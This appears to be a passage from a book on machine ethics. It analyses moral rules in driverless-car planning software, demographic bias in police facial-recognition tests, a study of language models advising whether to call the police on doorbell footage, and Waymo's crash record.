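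But that is an argument for democratic decisions, and a survey is a poor substitute for one. Respondents do not hear the other side or answer for the consequences, and nobody has to give reasons to the people who lose. Democracies also usually protect some rights from the majority, and a parliament with the authority to choose a rule can still choose a bad one. Awad and colleagues accept much of this, since they say public preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of policy.

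Public opinion is a better basis for choosing a rule when several are morally acceptable. Staying on course, choosing at random and alternating are all impartial. If nothing else separates them, people's preference for staying on course is a good reason to program cars to do that.

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium offers a middle course for harder questions. We begin with considered judgements, which people make calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake. We then look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, we revise whichever we are less sure of, and continue until the two fit together. A survey can supply some of the judgements, but all of them remain open to revision. Moral Machine users took something like a first step when they favoured saving high-status people but then, faced with the general question, set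 the slider to equality instead of endorsing their earlier choices.

### The girl and the older woman

Suppose a driverless car's brakes fail as it approaches a crossing. An eight-year-old girl is in its lane and a woman of 70 is in the next, and the car must hit one of them. Most Moral Machine choices favoured the young, as did most answers in Paulo and colleagues' study. Equal treatment forbids the car to consider age, and so does the code that a German government commission proposed in 2017. Awad and colleagues warn that officials who refuse to favour children will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car first sacrifices a child, but they don't claim that officials must follow public opinion.

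One principle that would explain the common judgement is that the car should save as many years of life as possible. The girl might lose 75 years and the woman 15. But women live longer than men on average, so the car would also have to kill a man of 30 rather than a woman of 30. Nearly all of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted men and women treated equally. The principle would also favour a healthy person over someone of the same age with a serious illness. People who reject these results cannot keep the principle in this form.

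A second principle is that everyone should have a fair chance of a full life. The woman has had 70 years and the girl only eight. This principle gives no reason to favour men or women of the same age over each other, or the healthy over the ill. Its defenders can add that age is unlike sex or race, because everybody who lives long enough is first young and then old. A rule that protects children would then treat people equally over their whole lives. This argument is strong, but it works less well for people who are already 70 when the rule begins, since the rule would put them at a disadvantage without ever having protected them.

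Moral Machine users favoured both saving more lives and saving the young, but these preferences can conflict when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the car can slow down a little, so that the impact would have a 5 per cent chance of killing the girl and a 15 per cent chance of killing the woman, who is frailer. A car that minimised expected deaths would then hit the girl. It would spare her only if it weighted her death more than three times as heavily as the woman's. None of the site's scenarios had users choose between odds like these.

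If engineers put such a weight into the cost formula, it would also affect ordinary driving. Even if the car never faced a dilemma, it would leave less room for a 70-year-old cyclist than for a younger one equally likely to be killed. Many people who would save the girl would probably object to this. They would then have to give up the weight or explain why it should apply only in an emergency.

It seems most defensible to keep age out of the choice between victims, but to have the car slow down for anyone likely to step into its path or be seriously injured. It would slow down near a school because children run into the road, and near a care home because the residents are frail. This respects equal treatment and gives children most of the protection people want for them. Someone who puts more weight on the chance of a full life could still reasonably hold that the car should spare the girl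 when the two risks are the same. Reflective equilibrium does not guarantee agreement, and if both views remain defensible after this kind of scrutiny, a legislature has to choose between them.

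## Simulation tests of moral rules in driving software

If a legislature decides how a car should divide risk between a cyclist and everyone else, engineers still have to write that decision into software and find out what the software does. They can test it in a simulation without endangering anyone, and run the same situation again under a different rule.

In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues found 48 "ethical machines" that researchers had built or described in enough detail for others to build. They distinguish top-down designs, in which engineers write down a moral theory, from bottom-up designs, in which the machine learns from data. Researchers have since tried both kinds in driving software.

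### From a rule to a path

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023, describes a top-down planner. Like other driving software, the planner generates many possible paths, scores them and follows the one with the best score. To apply moral rules, it also estimates the expected harm of each path to each road user. Before scoring, it sets aside any path that would exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless it has nothing better. It repeats this process ten times a second.

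To find the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts where each road user will probably go, with a spread of less likely positions around that path. Harm runs from 0 (nobody is hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). It depends mainly on how suddenly a collision would change a person's speed:

change in A's speed = mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B) × closing speed

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour hits the back of a bicycle travelling at 20. The cyclist and her bicycle weigh 90 kilograms, so the collision changes her speed by about 19 kilometres an hour and the car's by about 1. A formula fitted to American crash records then converts each change in speed into a probability of serious injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and people on foot or on bicycles. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out age, sex and damage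 to property.

### Scoring a close pass and a wide pass

Now suppose that the car can pass the cyclist closely or widely. The close pass has a 2 per cent chance of knocking her down, with a harm of 0.4 if it does, so her expected harm is 0.008. On the wide pass, her chance of being hit falls to 0.5 per cent, but there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a head-on collision, with a harm of 0.75 to the car's occupants and the same to the people coming the other way. No real car should accept odds as bad as these, but they keep the arithmetic simple. In thousandths:

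| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to the cyclist | 8 | 2 |
| Expected harm to the car's occupants | 0 | 3 |
| Expected harm to oncoming traffic | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |
| Largest expected harm to one party | 8 | 3 |
| Average gap between two parties | 5.3 | 0.7 |

Software that minimises the total cannot separate the two passes. If it protects whoever has the largest expected harm, it chooses the wide one.

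Geisslinger and colleagues think that no single principle is enough, so they combine four:

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average gap + w₃ × (greatest harm)^γ − w₁ × responsibility

They then add penalties for lost time and discomfort. The average risk is the total divided by the number of road users, so it is the same for both passes. The average gap measures inequality, and it favours the wide pass.

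The third term is meant to protect the worst off, but it measures the harm of the worst possible collision regardless of how likely that collision is. A head-on crash would be worse than knocking the cyclist down, so this term favours the close pass (0.4 against 0.75). People can therefore accept the principle of protecting the worst off and still disagree about which pass it requires.

The exponent γ reduces the influence of this term, because serious collisions are usually unlikely. If the three weights are equal and nobody is responsible for the danger, the formula selects the close pass when γ is 10 and the wide pass when γ is 20. Choosing γ is a moral decision, because it determines how much an unlikely disaster counts relative to a likelier injury.

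The responsibility term discounts the risk to people who created the danger. If the cyclist had ridden out against a red light and the software discounted her risk by a quarter, the close pass would total 6 and the wide pass 7.5, so a car that minimised the total would pass close to her. The term also applies a small permanent discount to the risk to motor vehicles, because their mass and speed create most of the danger in traffic. With a discount of a tenth for both vehicles and none for the cyclist, the wide pass would total 7.4 and the car would take it.

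These sums treat the discounts in the same way as the risks. The preprint's formula, however, averages the risks in its first term but only adds up the discounts in its last. With three road users, the risk to anyone whose discount was more than a third would count negatively, and the software would rate a path as better for putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say the software should never try to raise someone's risk for no benefit, so this is probably a notation error. Dividing the discounts by the number of road users would correct it.

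The maximum acceptable risk instead removes paths before the software scores them. A limit of 5 would rule out the close pass, while a limit of 2.5 would rule out both passes and leave the car waiting behind the cyclist. If no path meets the limit, the software chooses the one with the lowest risk cost, regardless of time and comfort.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of simulated traffic situations. Some scenarios come from recordings of real traffic, and others are dangerous situations designed by hand. They cover towns, country roads and motorways in several parts of the world. The researchers gave the ethical planner's principles equal weight and compared the planner with a selfish one that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. The selfish planner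 is a realistic comparison because Bonnefon and colleagues found that people would rather buy a car that protects them.

The researchers compared the 100 highest risks that each planner produced for each group of road users. The standard planner produced the highest risks for every group. The ethical and selfish planners exposed the car's occupants to similar risks, but the ethical one exposed people outside the car to much lower risks, especially pedestrians and cyclists. When the researchers added up the harm from simulated crashes, the ethical planner's advantage for people outside the car, taken together, almost disappeared, which they attributed partly to the small number of crashes.

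They could not test responsibility, because the other road users in these scenarios follow fixed paths and never react to the car.

In his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) replaced the equal weights with weights from an online survey. Unlike the Moral Machine's questions, the survey's questions included probabilities of harm. In one question, the first option gives one person an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other unhurt. The second gives one person a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20 per cent chance of a harm of 1, the maximum. Both options have a total expected harm of 0.48, so the answer shows whether someone cares more about equality or about avoiding the worst injury.

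Geisslinger calculated a set of weights for each of 247 people from nine such answers. On average they gave 53.5 per cent of the weight to minimising the total, 34.7 per cent to preventing the greatest harm and 11.7 per cent to equality. He does not present the weights as representative, because the group was 80 per cent male, mostly young and mostly German. He also points out that averaging conflicting opinions produces a compromise rather than a consensus.

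He then ran six versions of the planner through the 2,000 scenarios. The harm from all the crashes is shown below. We calculated the figures for other vehicles by subtracting those for pedestrians and cyclists from his total for everyone outside the car.

| What the planner minimises | Car's occupants | Pedestrians and cyclists | People in other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own risk | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
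| Total risk | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Inequality of risk | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Greatest possible harm | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| The three principles, with survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| No measure of risk | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

With the survey weights, pedestrians and cyclists suffered less than half as much harm as with the selfish planner, while total harm hardly changed. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car itself. But harm to the car's occupants rose by only 0.51, while harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07. Most of the added harm therefore fell on people who, unlike the passengers, had not chosen to ride in the car. Someone could defend this result because people in other vehicles are better protected than cyclists.

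The combination also produced almost the same results as minimising total risk. The difference for pedestrians and cyclists is 0.08, less than a tenth of the worst possible injury, and with so few crashes it may be due to chance. The simulation therefore gives good evidence that counting people outside the car matters, but little evidence that the extra principles matter at these weights.

The planner designed only to prevent the greatest possible harm left pedestrians and cyclists worse off than the selfish planner did. The likely reason is that, as with the two passes, a planner that ignores probability will choose a likely injury over an unlikely disaster.

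The maximum acceptable risk made more difference. When Geisslinger added a limit of 1 in 100,000 to the planner with the survey weights, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. With a stricter limit of 1 in a million, it rose to 12.73. He thinks this is because the other vehicles in the simulation follow fixed paths and will run into a car that slows down, which most real drivers would avoid doing. If so, the increase is probably a fault of the simulation and doesn't count against a strict limit.

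Later work has mostly changed parts of this design. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) modifies the risk model and uses a better prediction network. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes judging paths by how well they fit human reasons. The Technical University of Munich announced in *Autonomous driving* (2023) that it would try the original planner on a research car called EDGAR. The results in Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted that October, still come from simulation.

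### Learning a rule from human feedback

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) reports a bottom-up experiment. The decision head is a small neural network meant to take over when braking cannot prevent a collision. It can keep the car on course or swerve left or right.

The data consist of 200 invented scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions. The network takes one list as input and outputs one answer. The paper includes a picture from the CARLA driving simulator as an illustration, but the experiment involves no driving, real or simulated.

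A codebook defines the correct answer under each of two rules. The utilitarian rule is to hit as few pedestrians as possible, which means swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The Kantian rule is always to stay on course, which Mbrice and colleagues derive from Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never use a person merely as a means.

To train the network from human feedback, they asked two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, to compare pairs of outcomes and pick the more ethical. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each action a score that would predict these choices:

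probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 88 per cent if A leads by 2. The decision head then learned by trial and error to earn a high reward, which combined these scores, weighted at 0.7, with built-in safety terms, weighted at 0.3.

The software learned the Kantian rule reliably. With human feedback, it gave the correct utilitarian answer in only 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). When the researchers removed the feedback and rewarded the software directly, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The two figures are not quite comparable, since no number of correct answers out of 40 comes to 90.3 per cent, but the gap is too large for this to explain.

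The network trained on feedback probably learned neither the raters' morality nor the utilitarian rule. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to redirecting harm, and that the network faithfully learned this preference. But the network swerved right in some scenarios and never swerved left, although swerving left was correct in half of them. Neither a dislike of redirecting harm nor admiration for self-sacrifice would give a rater reason to favour swerving right. Mbrice and colleagues also report that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the raters' choices. Even if the network did learn the raters' preferences, there were only two raters, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge.

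The difference in learnability is not evidence for or against either moral theory. A network can satisfy the Kantian rule by ignoring its input and always giving the same answer, so Mbrice and colleagues use it only to check that their training works. The utilitarian rule is almost as easy to satisfy, because the input already contains the number of pedestrians in each direction, and a program could always answer correctly by picking the smallest of the three numbers.

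The Kantian rule also represents Kant's ethics poorly. A driver who swerves away from five people and hits a sixth does not use him as a means, because swerving would have saved the five even if he had not been there. The software also makes a choice when it keeps the car on course. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger et al., 2021) observes that a trolley has an initial setting, whereas a planner actively computes every path, including the one straight ahead.

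### The moral Turing test

If software did learn to judge as people do, some would say that it had become moral. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed calling a machine intelligent if someone exchanging written messages with it could not tell it from a human. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, suggest that a machine is likewise moral "for all practical purposes" if the people dealing with it cannot tell its moral behaviour from a human's. They leave open whether such a machine has real morality or only simulates it.

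This is a weak standard, because a machine passes by resembling people, who often behave badly. A car that squeezed past cyclists like an impatient commuter would pass, while one that always waited for a safe gap might fail for behaving better than people do, because observers would soon notice that no human was so patient. Surveillance software that singled out teenagers for no obvious reason would closely resemble the camera operators whom Norris and Armstrong watched.

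Berberich and Diepold could reply that they want machines to learn from moral exemplars, people of unusually good character, and that we could compare the machine with them instead. This would be an improvement, but somebody would have to choose the exemplars, perhaps by whether they left cyclists enough room. We could then check directly whether the car left enough room, without asking whether anyone could tell it from a human.

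The test may still help predict whether people will accept a machine, which is Berberich and Diepold's main concern. They expect people to reject machines that behave almost like humans but not quite, and an experiment could test that prediction.

### What a simulator cannot settle

Geisslinger and colleagues' experiment is much more informative than an imitation test because it shows that engineers can turn a moral principle into working software and that the choice of principle changes who gets hurt. This supports the behaviour claim. A planner that protects only its passengers works as designed, yet in the simulation it did more than twice as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as one that counted everybody's risk. Anyone who thinks passengers' lives are worth no more than other people's therefore has a reason to want a different planner.

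The experiment supports the reasoning claim less strongly. In *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, Geisslinger's co-author Poszler (2024) calls software with explicit ethical considerations an artificial moral agent, although she says that companies must program its decisions in advance. The planner stores weights and compares people's risks while driving, so it reasons morally in a thin sense that would also apply to Evans and colleagues' car. But the experiment did not include a car that kept fixed distances and speeds near cyclists, so we cannot tell whether this reasoning was needed to protect them.

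The results also depend on harm estimates that the simulation did not check against real injuries. In our example, the wide pass gave the occupants and the oncoming traffic an expected harm of 3 each. If the true chance of a head-on collision were twice the estimate, the wide pass would total 14, but the largest individual harm would still be the cyclist's 8 on the close pass. If the chance were three times the estimate, the occupants and the oncoming traffic would each face a harm of 9, and protecting the worst off would favour the close pass too. The software would still choose the wide pass, and a simulator that used the same estimate would not detect the error.

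Such mistakes are likely. Geisslinger's risk model covers uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not errors in detecting them or in locating the car itself. It also assigns some probability to places where vehicles cannot drive, which he says makes it underestimate the chance of a collision. Many of the scenarios are also deliberately extreme, and the best entries in a 2023 competition solved between 36 and 50 per cent of CommonRoad's problems, so the crash totals don't measure how often such a car would crash in ordinary traffic.

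Engineers could reduce these errors by comparing the predictions with recordings of real traffic and medical records from real crashes. These comparisons would not show which weights are right, because people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the weights. The planner that minimised inequality did the least harm to pedestrians and cyclists, 0.69 less than the planner that minimised total risk, but it did 5.42 more to its own passengers. Some of that extra harm may have benefited no one, since one way to make risks more equal is to endanger whoever was safest. A person who cares mainly about totals will reject this planner, while someone who thinks cyclists should not be put at risk for other people's convenience may want to keep part of it.

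## Laboratory tests of surveillance systems

Geisslinger's crash totals came from a simulator, so nobody could check whether a real cyclist would have been hurt as badly. Face-matching software is easier to test, because researchers can have real people walk past a camera and check whether the software identifies them correctly. They can also measure demographic differentials, which are differences in error rates between groups, for example by race, sex or age. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru drew attention to these differences in commercial software. But that software labelled faces as male or female rather than matching them to names, so its error rates are weak evidence about the systems that police use now.

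### How a test is run

The British tests of four products all use material that the National Physical Laboratory collected in the summer of 2022 for the study by Mansfield. Most of the 400 or so participants came from agencies that supply film extras, and the others were police cadets. Each participant had a barcode scanned after every walk past the cameras, so the researchers knew who had passed and when. The researchers ignored everyone else in the street, because nobody could check whether an alert for a stranger was right.

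The researchers run the software on the video twice. First they include the participants' photographs in the watchlist and count a miss whenever a participant walks by without a correct alert. Then they remove those photographs, so every alert for a participant is a false match. Both lists also contain nearly 180,000 custody photographs, about 30,000 for each sex among Asian, Black and white people. The lists are about 20 times as long as any the police had used by then, because with a realistic list the software would make too few mistakes to compare. The researchers calculate an error rate for each participant, average the rates within each group, and test whether the differences between groups are bigger than chance would readily produce.

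Even a real difference in recognition rates between age groups can be partly due to something other than age. At a threshold of 0.60, the NEC software recognised participants under 21 in 84 per cent of their walks and older participants in 90 per cent. Most of the youngest were cadets who came on the most crowded day. That day the software recognised people taller than 170 centimetres 91 per cent of the time and shorter people 77 per cent of the time, probably because others in the crowd hid the shorter people from the camera. Height therefore explained part of the apparent difference by age, and the police might reduce that difference by moving the camera.

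### Errors at a live camera

At a threshold of 0.56, the NEC software made at least one false match for 22 of the 111 Black participants (20 per cent), 8 of the 98 Asian participants (8 per cent) and 3 of the 170 white participants (2 per cent). At the default threshold of 0.60, six or seven people had a false match, depending on the software's other settings, and none was white. Mansfield judged the software equitable at 0.60, because chance could easily produce an imbalance that small, and recommended that the police use that threshold or a higher one.

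This is sensible advice, since a higher threshold flags fewer innocent people in every group. But finding no statistically significant difference does not show that the software treats the groups equally. If Mansfield had tested only 30 people, he would probably have found no significant difference at 0.56 either, and the software would have passed at that setting because the test was too small.

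The police and their critics drew different conclusions from his study. Big Brother Watch (2023) said that it confirmed "significant race and sex biases" but that the police could use settings to mitigate them. The group was right about race at the lower thresholds, but the evidence on sex is weak. At a threshold of 0.56, 16 women and 17 men had false matches, and the difference in recognition rates at 0.60 (87 per cent for women, 90 per cent for men) was not statistically significant.

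A police web page, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, reported no demographic variation in retrospective searches. The software put the right person first in every search where that person's photograph was in the database. When the photograph is missing, every face the software suggests is wrong, and this kind of error can make an innocent person a suspect. The police left out these errors, although 17 participants scored 0.56 or more for similarity to a stranger in such searches, and 11 of them were Black.

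### Bias in searches of the national database

In December 2025 the British government published a test of the Cognitec software that all police forces use to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The government's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. For the test, described in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers searched a set of about 180,000 images. They ran 3,513 searches for participants whose photograph was in the set and 3,914 for participants whose photograph was not.

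With no threshold, the software put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results at four thresholds. Every row except the first gives the percentage of searches for an absent person in which the software suggested at least one wrong face.

| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match found, when there was one | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% |
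| False matches, everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aged 12 to 20 | 33.8% | 13.5% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 44.5% | 20.0% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
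| Aged 30 to 41 | 36.9% | 15.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 15.7% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The most striking result is the difference between Black women and Black men, which an average for all Black people would hide. At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found only 87 per cent of Black people, compared with 91 per cent of white people and 98 per cent of Asian people. These differences matter when the police are trying to identify a missing person.

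According to the *Summary*, the software finds over 99 per cent of true matches at the threshold the police use, and is more likely to wrongly suggest people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The government did not say what that threshold is. In the test, only thresholds of about 0.80 or below found 99 per cent of matches, so the police were probably working in the range where a tenth or more of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match. The national database is also about a hundred times as large as the one in the test, so false matches should be far more common at the same threshold.

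In a retrospective search, a false match harms a stranger in the database rather than the person in the picture. That stranger usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person the police searched for, so the laboratory also calculated who would be wrongly suggested if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women, who account for about 1 per cent of arrests, would make up 9 per cent of the wrong suggestions, while White men, who account for 69 per cent of arrests, would make up 29 per cent. The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the software's bias does. That may be true, but the bias remains in this more realistic calculation, which still used a database with equal numbers from each group, unlike the national one.

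The government relies on trained operators to compare the faces by eye and on investigating officers to look for other evidence. The laboratory tested neither safeguard. The government asked the police inspectorate to examine how the police use the software, and the Home Office has bought a replacement. According to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

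### Software that made no mistakes

The National Physical Laboratory tested the replacement, made by Idemia, with the same photographs and published the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Correct matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922, while the best wrong match in each search scored between 1,077 and 3,051. Any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 therefore produced no errors in any group.

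Differences reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,212, the software made false matches in 2 per cent of searches overall, 3.8 per cent for Black women and 1.9 per cent for white men. These differences were not statistically significant and were much smaller than Cognitec's at a similar overall error rate. At a threshold of 7,727, the software made no false matches, but it found 97 per cent of Asian people, 95 per cent of white people and 92.5 per cent of Black people, a statistically significant difference.

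The police may find no threshold that works perfectly in practice. Most of the test photographs were clear and taken from the front, whereas investigators often start with footage from a doorbell, a dashcam or a security camera. Poor pictures would lower the scores of right pairs, and a database of 19 million would raise the highest scores of wrong pairs. Either change could close the gap between the two ranges of scores. The laboratory warns that the police may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

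The number of participants also matters, because a few people are unusually prone to false matches. The nearly 4,000 searches involve only about 400 people, 60 of them Black women. In Mansfield's study, one participant had a similarity score above 0.60 with five different strangers, and with the Corsight software, three people accounted for all seven false alerts at a threshold of 55. If 5 per cent of Black women were prone to false matches with the Idemia software, a random group of 60 would have about a 1 in 20 chance of including none of them, and taking more photographs of the same 60 women would not reduce that chance.

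### A crowd of 100,000

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a live camera, and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90 per cent of those 20 and falsely matches 1 in 10,000 of the others:

correct alerts = 20 × 0.9 = 18

false alerts = 99,980 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 10

About 36 per cent of the alerts are wrong, although the software wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of innocent passers-by. The percentages differ so much because innocent people vastly outnumber wanted ones. If only two wanted people had walked past, the same software would have sent about two correct alerts and ten false ones. A laboratory test can measure the error rates, but not how many wanted people will come down a particular street.

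Now suppose that a tenth of the crowd belongs to a group with five times the false match rate of everyone else. Its share of the false alerts is

(0.1 × 5) ÷ (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 36 per cent

This percentage matches the earlier one only by coincidence. If there are still ten false alerts in total, three or four involve the 10,000 people in the group and six or seven involve the other 90,000. An innocent person in the group has a 1 in 2,800 chance of a false alert, and an innocent person outside it has a 1 in 14,000 chance. Both rates are lower than the College of Policing's benchmark of 1 in 1,000.

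### Which errors should be equal

Even if the false match rate is the same for both groups, as many people would say it should be, alerts about one group can be wrong more often. Suppose every innocent person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being falsely matched, and only one of the 20 wanted people belongs to the smaller group. On average, the system then produces 0.9 correct alerts and one false alert about that group, and 17.1 correct alerts and nine false ones about the rest of the crowd. About 53 per cent of alerts about the smaller group are wrong, compared with 34 per cent of the others. An officer who responds to an alert by approaching someone is therefore more likely to be making a mistake if that person is from the smaller group.

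The engineers could make alerts equally reliable for both groups by halving the false match rate in the smaller group, but then innocent people in the rest of the crowd would face twice the risk of a false match that innocent people in the smaller group face. No test can determine which kind of equality to choose. Equal false match rates protect all innocent passers-by equally, while equally reliable alerts protect equally those whom an officer approaches. For a camera that scans everyone, equal false match rates seem more important, because passers-by run the risk. That is a value premise, and a police force that uses it to choose a threshold should state it openly.

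The size of an inequality also depends on how one measures it. With the Cognitec software, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 cuts the gap between the false match rates for Black women and white men from 63 percentage points to 37, but Black women's rate goes from about 9 times that of white men to 24 times. The software becomes less fair if judged by the ratio alone, but that would be a poor reason to keep the lower threshold, because raising it roughly halves false matches for Black women and reduces them by an even larger proportion for white men.

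Equality is not enough by itself, either. In our crowd, engineers could equalise the false match rates by raising everyone's to 1 in 2,800. This would produce about 36 false alerts instead of ten, without lowering anyone's risk of one. The planner that minimised inequality of risk on the road had a similar fault. A better standard would limit the false match rate for the worst-off group and require the police to reduce any difference they can without doing more harm elsewhere.

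Software that met this standard might still be wrong to use, as it would be in the van beside the lawful demonstration. But a search that often suggests wrong faces may be acceptable if the police are trying to identify a body and a careful examiner checks every suggestion before anyone contacts a family. The laboratory's figures help a police force estimate the harm each use would do, but the force also needs a good enough reason for that use.

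### Language models at the front door

Face-matching software is used to determine whether two pictures show the same person, which is a question of fact. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) instead asked language models to judge what somebody ought to do, in an experiment reported in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*. They used 928 Amazon Ring doorbell videos that residents had shared on a neighbourhood app in 2019. Each video showed one person near a home in the Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York area. Paid annotators recorded what the person was doing and found a theft, or an attempted or actual break-in, in 39 per cent of the videos.

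The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten still frames from each video. They asked each model whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. They asked each question three times.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that a crime was happening | under 1% | 0% | 12% |
| Recommended calling the police | 20% | 46% | 44% |
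| Recommended it where annotators saw no crime | 12% | 39% | 43% |
| Variance that the researchers could not explain | 63% | 75% | 90% |

(The two rows on recommendations leave out GPT-4's refusals, which were about four-fifths of its responses to the question about the police.)

A resident might reasonably call the police when no crime has happened, for example if a stranger tries to look through the windows at night. But the annotators' categories for innocent behaviour were waiting at the door, leaving again and talking to a resident. In neighbourhoods where white people were not the majority, Claude recommended calling the police in 45 per cent of videos with a crime and 45 per cent of those without one, so its recommendations there were useless as a warning of crime.

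Jain and colleagues then tried to predict the recommendations from the person's activity, skin tone and sex, the time of day and facts about the neighbourhood. Together these explained 37 per cent of the variance in GPT-4's answers, 25 per cent in Gemini's and 10 per cent in Claude's. They consider it arbitrary that other factors account for the rest. That conclusion is a little too strong, because they did not record clothing, facial expressions or objects, some of which might be relevant. The answers were not random either, since the models usually gave the same one when the question was repeated. But an innocent visitor could not know why the software had flagged her.

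The evidence of racial bias is mixed. The researchers found no sign that darker skin made the models more likely to recommend calling the police, but a test for skin-tone bias alone would have missed two patterns across neighbourhoods. With the other factors held constant, GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often in neighbourhoods with more white residents, although nobody had told them anything about the neighbourhood. When a video did show a crime, however, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in mostly white neighbourhoods (65 per cent against 52).

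All three models are more than two years old, so these percentages should not be applied to current ones. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, review research in which language models contradicted their own ethical judgements when a question was slightly reworded. This suggests that the problem is not limited to these three models or to doorbell cameras, but the experiment still needs to be repeated. A new version should also show the same frames to people, because Jain and colleagues did not measure how often residents would call the police themselves.

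An advocate of artificial moral agents could reply that these models were not built to reason well about policing, and that better ones might be able to. The models also failed at the factual question, since only 10 of GPT-4's 2,784 responses stated that a crime was happening. A model that recognised thefts reliably might give better advice. For now, the experiment supports Robbins's view that people should not leave such value judgements to software. A doorbell could instead tell the owner that somebody is at the door, and the owner might recognise a neighbour.

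## Crash and incident records of driverless cars

Geisslinger could only simulate the harm his planner would do, but driverless taxis now have a crash record on real streets. That record is hard to compare with human drivers' because people and driverless taxi companies report different crashes. American companies must report theirs to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Until 2025 they had to include incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported.

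### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, tried to remove this difference. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with all human drivers in the same areas and years. They read the account of each Waymo crash from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept every crash in which an airbag went off, but excluded those in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

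By this standard, 22 per cent of 736 crashes on public roads counted, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The cars had driven about 50 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, so

crash rate = 64 ÷ 50 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower, and its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower.

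The researchers had to judge which crashes to keep. But even if they wrongly left out 32 Waymo crashes, half as many as they kept, Waymo's crash rate would still be less than half the human rate. Their method probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should in comparison with human drivers, since real people often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report.

Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample was small. The study provides almost no evidence about other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

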